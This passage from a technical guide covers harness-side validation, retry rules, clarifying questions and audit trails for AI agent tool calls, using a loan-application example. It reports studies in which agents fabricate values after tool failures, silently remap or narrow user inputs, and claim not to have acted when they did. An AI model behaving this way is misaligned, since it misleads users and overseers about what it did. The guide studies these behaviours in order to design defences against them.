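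Some checks are possible only in the tool. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) describes a flight-booking tool that requires a future date in the form dd/mm/yyyy. A schema can describe the pattern, but whether a date is in the future depends on when the call arrives. The tool-call section of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all tool inputs, so checks in other layers supplement the server's checks.

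The harness is the only layer that has the whole conversation, so it is the natural place to compare "employed" with what the applicant wrote. It also controls whether the model gets another attempt. The loan system therefore needs validation in both the tool, which has the lender's rules, and the harness, which has the applicant's words.

### How a rejection reaches the model

Programs that use the Model Context Protocol exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a simple format in which a reply contains either a `result` or an `error`. Suppose the loan tool runs on such a server and the model sends "unpaid_leave". A server following the older rules could reply:

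```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Invalid params" }
}
```

This is a protocol error. The client, the part of the harness that communicates with the server, handles it and often doesn't pass it to the model. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification listed invalid arguments among these errors. By June 2025 the text was ambiguous, because it treated "invalid arguments" as protocol errors but "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, which go back to the model.

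fredericbarthelet had seen the effect in Cursor, a coding tool. When a user gave only a day and month, Cursor typically sent a date in 2024, which was already past, and repeated the rejected request three times without learning what was wrong. His proposal, known as SEP-1303, made every failed check on a tool's arguments a tool execution error. The server now replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
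  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "employment_status: \"unpaid_leave\" is not accepted. ..."
    }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The JSON-RPC exchange succeeded, and `isError` shows that the tool failed. The harness adds the text to the conversation, where the model can read it. The November specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) lists input validation errors under tool execution errors, as does the July 2026 version. Unknown tool names and malformed requests are still protocol errors.

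The 2026 text says that clients "SHOULD" give tool execution errors to the model. In a specification, that word is a strong recommendation, so a client can follow the standard and still withhold the error. A developer can check whether a client passes errors on by sending a bad value and reading what the model receives.

On the server side, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, explains that the library turns almost any exception in a tool's code into a tool error. The model then reads the exception's message, so text that a programmer wrote for a log file also serves as an instruction to the model.

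### What the error should contain

Li and colleagues collected good and bad examples of rejection messages. The gateway's 113 rejections all named the argument and listed its legal values, in the form `expected one of "1-10" | "11-50"`. The vendors' 14 rejections all read "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which identifies neither the argument nor its legal values.

A 400 error with no explanation may have nothing to do with the values in the call. One vendor returned it when requests arrived too quickly, although HTTP has a separate code, 429, for that. A model that took the error for a rejection might replace a correct value. The researchers repeated each such call after a pause, since throttling would usually have ended by then and a real rejection would recur. A harness can repeat a search in the same way, but it should repeat a loan application only if the tool validates a call before recording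 anything.

Li and colleagues argue that a model can repair a call after the first kind of error but can only guess after the second. That is plausible, but these counts don't test it, because a program generated the calls and no model tried to correct them.

A list of legal values also makes it easier to choose a wrong one. A model that sees the loan tool's four statuses can correct "Self-employed" to "self_employed", but it can just as easily change "unpaid_leave" to "employed", and both new calls pass validation.

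In an example from the official guide, a tool reads notes by identifier, and a call passes "drafts", which doesn't exist. The error lists the only known identifier, "welcome", and according to Model Context Protocol, the model then retries with an identifier that exists. Someone who asked for their drafts would get the welcome note. The guide's delete tool leaves the list out of its error, which is better because the same retry would delete the wrong note.

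For the loan tool the list is worth including, as long as the error also offers a way out:

```text
employment_status: "unpaid_leave" is not accepted.
Accepted values: employed, self_employed, unemployed, retired.
Resend only if one of these is the same status in a different spelling.
Otherwise call refer_to_staff. Do not choose the closest value.
```

The last two lines are only instructions, and a model may ignore them. The harness has to enforce them.

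### An automatic repair that changed the request

*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETO, a framework that helps small models use several tools in sequence. Before each call, a check called the Schema Gate looks for missing fields, wrong types and values outside an enum. It also drops unknown fields. If a call fails this check or fails when it runs, the software first tries predefined edits, such as deleting an unexpected field. If those don't work, a model rewrites the arguments. The new call must also pass the gate, and the software attempts at most five repairs per task.

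In the paper's example of a successful repair, a user wants comedies from 2000 to 2019. The model sends "2000-2019" as the year, and the service rejects it because a year must have four digits. The repair model then sends "2000", and the service returns films from that year only. The paper describes this as a correct interpretation of the service's format.

The repaired call leaves out nineteen of the twenty years the user asked for. A faithful repair would have made twenty calls, one for each year, but the repair prompt requires exactly one. It also forbids plain text, so the model couldn't report the problem. In the paper's formal description, the repair step receives the arguments, the schema and the error diagnosis, but not the user's request, so it can't judge whether a change is faithful. Like the AI SDK repair pattern, the design by Zhe and colleagues keeps repairs out of the main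 conversation.

On a benchmark with 765 solvable tasks, an open model with 7 billion parameters solved an average of 49.5% with RETO and 12.2% with an earlier search method. This increase doesn't measure the effect of repair alone, because most of RETO's design concerns sorting the tools into stages and showing the model only a few at a time. Removing only the repair step lowered scores on the three test sets where the researchers tried it. They don't report how many repairs changed what the user had asked for.

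### A retry rule

The harness can prevent this kind of repair by comparing the new value with the old one before it runs the call. A workable rule for the loan tool has five parts:

1. Keep the first rejected value and the applicant's own words until the request is finished.
2. If the error doesn't identify a bad value, don't let the model change any. Repeat the call unchanged if that is safe, or stop.
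3. If the new value differs from the first rejected one only in form, run the call and log both values.
4. If it differs in any other way, block the call and send the matter to the applicant or a member of staff. Leaving the argument out counts as a difference.
5. Allow one automatic correction per argument and three rejected calls per request, then stop and report that the tool hasn't run.

The third part needs a test that software can apply without judging meaning. For a list of words, two lines of Python are enough:

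```python
def form(value):
    return re.sub(r"[\s_-]", "", value).casefold()
```

The function removes spaces, underscores and hyphens, and ignores capitalization. "Self-employed" and "self_employed" both become "selfemployed", so the harness allows the change. "Unpaid_leave" and "employed" remain different. The function is unsuitable for numbers, because it would turn the range "1-10" into "110".

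It also treats "freelance" and "self_employed" as different, so the harness would ask an unnecessary question. If the lender's definitions make them equivalent, the developer can add the pair to a short list of approved conversions. This is safer than letting the model decide each time, because a person has read the definitions and the same input is always handled the same way.

The table follows both applicants through the rule:

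| Step | Self-employed applicant | Applicant on unpaid leave |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first call | Self-employed | unpaid_leave |
| Validation | Rejects the value and lists the four statuses | Rejects the value and lists the four statuses |
| The model's second call | self_employed | employed |
| Comparison with the first value | Same form | Different |
| What the harness does | Runs the call and logs both values | Blocks the call and repeats the instruction to refer |
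| What happens next | The lender's software assesses the application | The model asks the applicant or refers her to staff |

The harness has to compare each retry with the first rejected value. If it used the most recent one, the model could send "employed" a second time after the block, and the two identical values would pass. If the schema has an "other" option, the harness can let the model switch to it, because "other" leads to a member of staff rather than a decision.

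The caps are a matter of judgement, and no study has tested them. One correction should be enough when the error lists the accepted spellings. If the corrected call also fails, the cause is probably something the model can't fix, such as the harness and the tool having different versions of the list.

### When the first call is already valid

If the model writes "employed" in its first call, no layer rejects anything and the rule never applies. Catching this error requires checking what the value means. *Gecko*, the simulation environment, uses a second model for this check, which reads the schema, the user's task and the proposed arguments. In the paper's example, a tool takes a stock ticker and the call contains "Apple Inc.", which is a valid string, but the tool's description calls for "AAPL".

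*Gecko* reports that, on a public set of single function calls, GPT-4o caught 71% of such errors, the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano 69%, and the open model Qwen2.5-7B 63%. None of them rejected a correct argument. The small gap suggests that a cheaper model may be good enough for this check, but all three missed about a third of the errors. Removing argument validation lowered the system's accuracy by only 1.5%.

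The loan case may be harder. A ticker has a recognisable format, whereas someone on unpaid leave can reasonably be called "employed" in ordinary English. The second model could detect the mismatch only if the schema contains the lender's definition, "draws a wage now". The check could also still hold up a sound application, even though it accepted every correct argument in one benchmark.

A second model is still worth its cost for checking a field that determines a loan decision, provided it can only stop the call. If it can also rewrite the arguments, it becomes another repair step.

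### Does an explicit failure help?

Two experiments compare failures that the software reports with failures it doesn't. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 tasks in simulated systems such as travel booking and share trading. In most runs, the software introduced one fault partway through. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected an argument as if its name had changed, or returned a plausible but wrong value. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

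| What happened | Agent treated it as a problem | Extra steps | Runs that reached the limit of 15 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | – | 23.2% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 0.53 | 24.8% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 1.47 | 29.3% |
| Renamed argument ("schema drift") | 91.2% | 1.85 | 31.7% |
| Wrong value, no error | 58.8% | 0.56 | 25.9% |

Agents noticed the three explicit errors about equally often and missed the wrong value in 41% of runs. Prompting two of the models to check every result made no difference. Models with a reasoning phase noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without one, so a lender shouldn't assume a reasoning model makes validation unnecessary.

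Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value, then examined what the model told the user. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the tool reported an error, none of 172 answers was dishonest. When it reported success, 45.3% of answers were dishonest if the value was redacted, and 3.5% if the response was cut off before the value.

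That range complicates the paper's conclusion that the error signal explains almost everything. A cut-off response carries no error signal but still led to few dishonest answers, probably because it contained nothing that looked like an answer. A rejection has both advantages, since it reports the failure and returns no result to repeat. The warnings that Dip and colleagues gave their agents may have worked so badly because each came with a number to report.

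The researchers also tested a short instruction telling the model to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before its answer. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. A general request to verify the result only reduced them to 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the version. This supports naming an alternative such as `refer_to_staff` in the error. However, every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the figures don't show how often the model would write FAILED after a usable one.

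Neither experiment measured the trap described above. Sethi and colleagues studied unusable results, and Kraishan's renamed argument had a correct replacement. An agent that noticed a rejection, changed its call and finished the task with a false status would still count among the 91.2%. The evidence supports rejecting bad values openly, but the comparison in the harness is based on reasoning, not a trial.

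### What strictness costs

The renamed argument gives the best available estimate of how much retrying lengthens a run. It added 1.85 steps on average, more than any other fault, and 31.7% of those runs reached the limit, compared with 23.2% of runs without a fault. Agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in 17.6% of the runs, but they rarely repeated an identical call (1.8%). Loops in which the model keeps changing its arguments are therefore more common, and a rule that blocks only exact repeats would miss them.

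A permanent rule would probably cause more trouble than the faults in the experiment. Each of those faults occurred once and later calls worked normally, so the agent could have succeeded by sending the rejected call again. The loan tool will reject "unpaid_leave" every time the agent sends it.

However, rejections should be infrequent when the schema lists its values. At the rate Li and colleagues found (3 calls in 395), and with about two extra steps per rejection, rejecting invalid values adds one step in roughly 70 calls. The figures come from different models and tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that latency is a weak argument for silent repair. A list that leaves out common cases will cause far more rejections, which can be fixed by adding those cases.

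Abandoned tasks are a more serious problem. After the argument was renamed, agents ended in the same state as a fault-free run 59.2% of the time. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, so most of the apparent loss may be ordinary variation. There is a small effect in one version of the analysis, which accounts for differences between models. When the tool disappeared and no retry could replace it, agents matched a fault-free run 39.9% of the time.

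The case of the applicant on unpaid leave is more like that of the missing tool, because no rewording makes her status acceptable. Completion rates are misleading in such cases because they count an agent that correctly stops as a failure and can count a search for films from 2000 as a success. A lender that judges its harness by completed applications will be tempted to loosen the retry rule for the applicants the rule protects.

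When a call is blocked, the harness can hold the application and keep what the applicant has already entered, so she has to wait but doesn't have to start again.

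## Asking the user or stating the assumption

Once the harness has blocked a guess, the system can ask the applicant, stop and hand the application to a member of staff, or proceed with a listed value and tell the applicant what it assumed.

### What the applicant reads

For the applicant on unpaid leave, the three messages could read as follows:

| Response | Message |
|---|---|
| Ask | "You wrote that you are on unpaid leave. The lender accepts four statuses: employed (you draw a wage now), self-employed, unemployed (you have no job to go back to) and retired. Does one of them fit, or none?" |
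| Stop | "I haven't submitted your application, because the lender's system has no status for unpaid leave. A member of staff will review it. You don't need to enter anything again." |
| State the assumption | "You wrote that you are on unpaid leave. The system doesn't list that, so I entered 'employed' because you have a job to return to. If that is wrong, tell me and I'll correct it." |

All three messages mention her unpaid leave, so she can see which detail caused the problem. A vague disclaimer such as "We may have adapted some of your details to fit our system" could appear under every application, and it gives her nothing to check because it includes neither the old value nor the new one.

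*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) similarly contrasts "I need more information", which leaves the user to work out what is missing, with a targeted question that identifies the field and how the agent will use the answer. The question also needs a "none" option. Otherwise the applicant has to pick the nearest of the four statuses, which means she does the remapping herself.

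### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is to ask when

```
p × L > c
```

Here p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the loss from asking, counting both the user's time and the chance that the user gives up. The product p × L is the average loss from guessing.

Suppose an applicant writes only "on leave". Most people who write this are on paid leave and count as employed, but 15 in 100 are not, so p = 0.15. Asking costs $6 and a wrong loan decision costs $400 (all these figures are invented). Guessing then costs 0.15 × $400 = $60 on average, ten times as much as asking, so the system should ask.

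Now suppose a user is searching a staff directory, and a wrong filter wastes $0.50 of her time. With the same p, guessing costs 0.15 × $0.50 = $0.075 on average, so a question wouldn't be worth asking even if it cost only $0.10. The system should apply the most likely filter and state the assumption.

The lender only needs to know whether p is above c/L, the value at which the two sides of the rule are equal. For the loan, c/L is 1.5%, so asking is right unless the guess is correct more than 98.5% of the time. For the search filter, spending $6 to ask would be wrong even if the guess always failed.

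The rule assumes that some answer would let the call go ahead. That is true if the applicant says she is "on leave" but not if she says "on unpaid leave", because all four statuses are then false under the lender's definitions. Asking is still useful if she may have described her situation loosely, for example if she returns to work tomorrow. If she answers "none", the system has to stop.

Stating an assumption also reduces L, but only if the user reads the statement in time and can undo the result. For example, a user who sees that a search returned the wrong people can run it again, but an applicant who learns of the assumption along with her rejection can only appeal.

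### How often models stop or ask by themselves

Models could in principle apply such a rule without help. AGENTABSTAIN, the paired-task benchmark mentioned earlier, gives an idea of how well they would do. Liu and colleagues generated its 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one thing (the request, the environment or the tools), so that a model has to act in one and explicitly refuse or ask in the other. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

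In five of the eight categories, the reason to hold back is visible before the agent uses any tool: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes or insufficient tools. In the other three it appears during the work, as a tool failure, conflicting evidence or an emerging risk. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model passed, overall and in the two categories closest to the loan case:

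| Model | All categories | Ambiguous action | Insufficient tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 33.3 | 96.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4 | 36.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 75.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7 | 43.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5 | 47.8 | 53.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2 | 33.3 | 72.1 |
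| GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 54.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6 | 36.7 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7 | 28.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 43.3 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4 | 36.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 19.2 | 38.0 |

Insufficient tools was the easiest category, averaging 67%, while ambiguous actions averaged 39%. The loan case resembles both categories. The tool can't express the applicant's status, but nothing seems to be missing because a loan tool exists and "employed" looks usable. The lower scores are therefore probably the better guide to this case, though no category directly tests values outside a tool's allowed list.

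Small differences in the table mean little because each model ran each task once, the overall scores are uncertain by about 5.5 points, and each category has only 30 to 39 pairs. The benchmark also gives equal credit for refusing and asking, and nobody answers the agent's questions, so the scores don't show whether models choose well between the two.

In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no wrong action but never refused or asked. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures. The lender should too, because an applicant who hears nothing doesn't know that her application has stopped.

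### Why the operator should set the rule

The same benchmark shows that models take little account of L. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information. A model that weighed the consequences should have been more careful with the first kind. Three models attempted a simulated $5,000,000 bank transfer that they should have refused, and it failed only because the account held too little money.

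Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should determine which actions need approval. A model can misjudge what is sensitive, and someone can talk it into treating a risky action as routine. Where to draw the line is also often a legal or business decision, which belongs in the system's configuration. For the lender, the configuration could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "assess_loan.employment_status": {
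    "no_match": "ask",
    "still_no_match": "stop"
  },
  "search_staff.department": {
    "no_match": "state_assumption"
  }
}
```

Operators can also get L wrong. A lender that counts only its own losses will set L too low, because when it wrongly rejects an applicant, it loses some interest but the applicant may lose much more.

The model's own estimate of p is no better a basis for the decision. The decision models mentioned earlier could be confident even when every choice was wrong. With employment status, the model is probably confident for the same reason it is wrong. A model that interprets "employed" in its everyday sense won't detect a mismatch that would lower its confidence.

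The lender can instead estimate p by having staff check a sample of its past applications against what the applicants meant. The lender should ask until staff have checked about 200 cases without finding an error, which as a rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that p is below 1.5%.

### The case for rewarding a pause

*Designing for Doubt* attributes agents' tendency to proceed without asking to incentives. Human raters in training tend to prefer confident answers. Many benchmarks score only the final state, so an agent that guesses a missing record number correctly gets full credit, while one that asks may run out of steps. Companies also track completion rates, which fall when an agent asks more questions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the result compliance bias.

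Their remedy is "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the next tool call, names the unmet condition and leads to a specific next step. They distinguish three conditions:

| Gap | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when there are two Sarahs and the tool requires a reason | Ask for the missing fields by name |
| Verification | The agent can't tell whether a server has restarted | Run one limited check, then continue or hand over |
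| Authority | The user hasn't approved a payment | State what the action will do and ask for approval |

They put these checks in software that runs before each tool call, where the model can't skip them. To test the design, they ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and server management. In 120 scenarios the agent should have paused, and in 24 the user had already supplied or approved everything. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused, then the share of safe ones that it completed:

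| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checks before each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

The argument about incentives is convincing, but the experiment is weaker than the table suggests. The prompt for the condition without a policy included "Do not delay", which encourages the behaviour the paper criticises. The condition with checks used the same prompt as the middle column, plus an instruction not to ask again after the user had confirmed. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 completed few safe tasks in the middle column because they kept asking for confirmation, so the added instruction may explain much of their recovery. A fair comparison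 would include that instruction in both prompts.

The sample is also small. All 144 scenarios are variations on 24 originals, and GPT-4o's 4.2% is one completed task out of 24. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and says it may not extend to other fields, including financial transactions.

A more basic problem is that the design's specification check looks for absent fields, so it misses a silent remapping that fills the field with "employed". The approval step is more useful. If the approval request names the key details, the applicant would see "8,000 euros, status: employed" before the tool runs. She can then object, provided the request also tells her what the lender means by "employed".

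### Does it help to know the permitted values?

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of handling an ambiguous request. In one, the model guesses immediately. In another, it decides whether to ask a question in ordinary language. In the paper's own method, the model marks each field as settled, ambiguous or missing, and the system asks about every field that isn't settled. The paper tests this method with and without the list of candidate values.

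The tests used general-knowledge questions with several possible readings, and flight bookings in which the traveller hadn't chosen among eight airlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered this share of the ambiguous items correctly:

| Method | General questions | Flight bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 33% | 0% |
| Ask if the model wants to | 41% | 68% |
| Check each field, with the values | 51% | 72% |
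| Check each field, without the values | 35% | 72% |

Knowing the values accounted for nearly all the gain on the general questions and none of it on the bookings. Fleming and colleagues explain that anyone can notice that a traveller hasn't named an airline, but recognising an ambiguous question requires knowing its possible readings. The loan case is probably closer to the general questions, because "on unpaid leave" seems complete until the model compares it with the lender's definitions. An applicant who says nothing about work is more like the traveller, because the missing information is easy to notice.

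The method would do less well with real people, because in the experiment a program answered every question correctly. The flight data contain only 57 ambiguous bookings, and each result comes from a single run. Accuracy also rose on bookings where the airline wasn't in doubt, from 23% with guessing to 66%, so some of the benefit didn't come from clarifying which airline the user wanted.

### A tool that asks for more input

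A tool on a Model Context Protocol server can also ask the question itself. Before July 2026, the server did this by sending the client a separate request in the middle of the call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces that method with an "input required" result, which a server can return when it can't finish a call without more information. If the model sends "unpaid_leave" to the loan tool, the server could reply:

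```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "status": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "The lender has no status for unpaid leave. Does one of these fit you?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
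              "employment_status": {
                "type": "string",
                "oneOf": [
                  { "const": "employed", "title": "Employed: I draw a wage now" },
                  { "const": "self_employed", "title": "Self-employed" },
                  { "const": "unemployed", "title": "Unemployed: I have no job to go back to" },
                  { "const": "retired", "title": "Retired" },
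                  { "const": "none", "title": "None of these" }
                ]
              }
            },
            "required": ["employment_status"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "..."
  }
}
```

The exchange then takes four steps:

1. The client shows the applicant the message and a form with the five options.
2. She submits an answer, declines, or closes the form.
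3. The client sends the original call again under a new `id`, with her answer in `inputResponses` and an exact copy of `requestState`.
4. The server finishes the call or asks again.

The `requestState` string lets the server resume without storing anything between the two calls. Because it passes through the client, someone could tamper with it, so a lender has to sign or encrypt it and reject any copy that fails the check.

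The form is better than an ordinary error because it sends the applicant's choice to the server without the model having to interpret it. The retry rule should let the new value through because she chose it herself.

A server that can ask the user may still end up with a guess. The form can contain a default value, and Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) recommends that clients pre-fill it. A form that opens with "employed" already selected would steer the applicant, so this field shouldn't have a default. If the applicant declines the question or closes the form, the server shouldn't treat that as consent to any status. The server can also use `sampling/createMessage` to ask a language model instead of the user. That may be fine for summarising a document, but here it would only produce another guess.

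A server must not send a form to a client that hasn't declared support for forms. It can return a normal tool error instead. Even a client that supports forms may never reply, so the server shouldn't record the application as submitted until the second call has succeeded.

If the model's first call already contains "employed", the server has no reason to return a form.

### An argument that records the interpretation

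The model can also write its interpretation in the tool call. *Explainable AI Agents* (Tzolov, 2025) describes a feature of Spring AI, a Java framework for building applications on language models, that adds fields to a tool's schema before the model sees it. When the model calls the tool, the framework passes the extra fields to the application and can remove them before running the tool. The tool doesn't change, which is useful when it belongs to another company or, like the loan tool, rejects undeclared fields.

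Tzolov's example asks the model for its reasoning, its confidence and notes to remember. A lender could define two more specific fields:

```java
public record Interpretation(
    @ToolParam(description = "The applicant's own words about her work, copied exactly", required = true)
    String statusSource,

    @ToolParam(description = "What you assumed when choosing the status, or 'none'", required = true)
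    String statusAssumption
) {}
```

For the applicant on unpaid leave, the model might then write:

```json
{
  "amount": 8000,
  "employment_status": "employed",
  "statusSource": "on unpaid leave",
  "statusAssumption": "Unpaid leave counts as employed because she still has a job."
}
```

A surfaced assumption is a note in the call that the model interpreted a value and how it did so. The application should store this note with the call, and can show it to the applicant or hold the call for review. Tzolov recommends adding only the fields that the application needs, because each one uses tokens and too many can confuse the model.

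The model's account in such fields may be incomplete, or invented to justify a choice it has already made. Tzolov presents the feature as a way to see why a model acted, but reports no test of whether the stated reasons are true. In AGENTABSTAIN, the agent acted and then claimed that it hadn't in 2.6% of the runs in which it should have held back. This was much more common with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of the tasks that involved a real change.

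Omission is probably the bigger problem. A model that doesn't notice the mismatch will write "none" in the assumption field, so that entry isn't evidence that nothing changed. Tzolov's confidence field has the same weakness, because the model would write "high" next to an error it hadn't noticed.

The source field is more useful, because software can check it without trusting the model's explanation. Once the harness has checked the quotation against the applicant's message, it can compare the quoted words with the chosen status as the retry rule does, including the list of approved conversions. If they don't match, the harness writes the notice itself:

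```text
You wrote: "on unpaid leave"
We will submit: "employed" (you draw a wage now)
```

The comparison always gives the same result for the same two values, and the notice appears even when the model reports no assumption. The comparison can't explain why the model chose "employed" or judge whether the change matters. It will also flag harmless conversions, such as "I work in a bakery" to "employed", until someone adds them to the approved list. The lender can treat these flags as quick confirmations, since the applicant only has to read two lines.

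The model can still defeat the check by quoting selectively. If the applicant writes "I have a job but I'm on unpaid leave", the model could copy "I have a job", which does appear in her message. Showing her the full sentence would help. Asking for her employment status in a separate text box would be more reliable, because the harness could then take her whole entry as the source value without the model selecting it.

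## Keeping an audit trail that shows the change

If every control misses the substitution and the lender turns the applicant down, she may complain. Whoever reviews the complaint depends on the audit trail, the stored record used to reconstruct how the system reached a decision. A log of tool calls isn't enough, because it begins after the value has changed.

### Why the ordinary log looks correct

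Take the version of the case in which constrained decoding turned unpaid leave into "unemployed". An ordinary log entry might read:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:22Z",
  "tool": "assess_loan",
  "arguments": { "amount": 8000, "employment_status": "unemployed" },
  "validation": "passed",
  "status": "success",
  "result": { "decision": "declined", "reason": "unemployed" }
}
```

The status "unemployed" is on the list, the call passed validation, the tool ran, and the lender's rules decline unemployed applicants. The reason in the refusal letter matches the log, but it is false, because the lender defines an unemployed person as someone with no job to go back to, and this applicant has one.

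A more careful reviewer couldn't detect the change from the log entry either, because an applicant who really had lost her job would leave the same entry, apart from the time. Rerunning the lender's software on the logged arguments would only produce the same refusal. If the model had written "employed", the lender would have approved the loan, and probably nobody would have opened the log.

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes a similar failure on a healthcare platform where insurance analysts query claims data in ordinary language. A clinical reviewer asked for readmission rates since January 2024 among Medicare Advantage members with heart failure. The agent returned a reasonable-looking number, but the reviewer found three mistakes:

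- The figure also covered people in Original Medicare, the government-run alternative to the private Medicare Advantage plans.
- The list of diagnosis codes was out of date and omitted newer codes for heart failure.
- The period started a year too early.

The automated evaluation missed all three because the query ran and its output looked plausible. When the consultants traced the request, they found outdated clinical definitions and no metadata to distinguish the two kinds of plan. Outsiders can't check the details because Thoughtworks doesn't name the client. Thoughtworks also uses the story to introduce its own method for managing agents.

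Comparing the request with the executed query would expose the wrong start date and the missing plan filter. It might not expose the outdated codes, because the query could use the right diagnosis group while the group's definition was old. To catch that mistake, the record also needs to include the version of the definitions. The clinical reviewer also knew what she had asked for, whereas the lender's reviewer sees only "unemployed".

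### The fuller record

A record that exposes the substitution needs these fields for each argument that can affect the decision:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source value | The applicant's words, copied exactly |
| Source location | The message and the position of the words in it |
| Value written | What the model put in its raw call, before any parsing or repair |
| Value executed | What the tool acted on |
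| Change | The component that changed the value, and the rule it applied, if any |
| Schema version | The list and definitions that the model received |
| Validator result | Whether the call passed and, if not, which constraint failed |
| Message to the user | The exact answer the applicant received |
| Decision identifier | The number that links the record to the loan decision |

Suppose the applicant's message was "I want to borrow 8,000 euros. I am on unpaid leave." The completed record would be:

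```json
{
  "decision_id": "L-20418",
  "argument": "employment_status",
  "source_value": "on unpaid leave",
  "source_location": { "message": "m1", "start": 35, "end": 50 },
  "value_written": "unemployed",
  "value_executed": "unemployed",
  "changed_by": "model, strict mode on",
  "rule": null,
  "schema_version": "2026-10",
  "validator_result": "passed",
  "message_to_user": "We can't offer you this loan because you are unemployed."
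}
```

The reviewer can now see the mismatch by reading two lines, even though the validator result is still "passed".

The harness can work out who changed the value by comparing the three values in order, without asking the model:

| Source value | Value written | Value executed | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| on unpaid leave | employed | employed | The model |
| underemployed | underemployed | unemployed | The harness, by fuzzy matching |
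| on unpaid leave | on_unpaid_leave | employed | The lender's software, by its default |

The last row works only if the executed value comes from the tool, because the harness has a record only of what it sent. The tool should therefore return the status it used along with its decision.

Harmless conversions also make the written value differ from the source value, but for those the rule field can refer to an entry in the lender's list of approved conversions. Reviewers should look first at changes with an empty rule field.

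The source value can come from a separate text box or from a checked quotation in the model's call. If the quotation arrives through Spring AI's extra arguments, the application has to save it with the decision identifier. The logging code in Tzolov's example has no such identifier, so a lender that copied the code couldn't match a log line to a loan.

If a call passes through another company, the audit trail also needs that company's identifier for the call. Monid, the gateway in *SilentProbe*, returns a run identifier for every call, and the study's public data include these identifiers. An operator that stores this identifier can ask the company what it received and forwarded, though the company can't supply the applicant's words because it never had them.

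### Can a reviewer recover her words?

To test the record, a reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation and can't ask the developers uses it to write down what the applicant said about her work. The record fails if the reviewer can't write "on unpaid leave".

The ordinary log doesn't include the applicant's original words. A model's paraphrase, such as "the applicant is not currently working", can't replace them because it already contains an interpretation. A stored chat transcript is adequate only if the reviewer can find it from the decision identifier and the lender hasn't deleted it.

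To run the test, one person draws a sample of decisions and keeps the original messages, while a colleague works from the records alone. The sample should include applicants who used unusual words, because a record that contains "employed" tests little if the applicant typed "employed". Passing the test means only that someone can find out whether a decision was correct.

### Finding every affected decision

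After discovering one bad mapping, the lender has to find the other applicants it affected. If a rule made the change, the search is exact:

```sql
SELECT decision_id FROM argument_log
WHERE rule = 'closest_match_v3';
```

When the model made the change, there is no rule to search for, so the lender has to search the applicants' words:

```sql
SELECT decision_id, source_value, value_executed FROM argument_log
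WHERE argument = 'employment_status'
  AND source_value ILIKE '%leave%';
```

This query doesn't filter on "unemployed" because the model may have turned the same phrase into "employed" for other applicants, and those decisions are wrong too. It will also return some people on paid leave, who belong under "employed", and miss anyone who wrote "sabbatical" or "my employer has stopped paying me for now". Staff should therefore also read the distinct source values that have no approved conversion.

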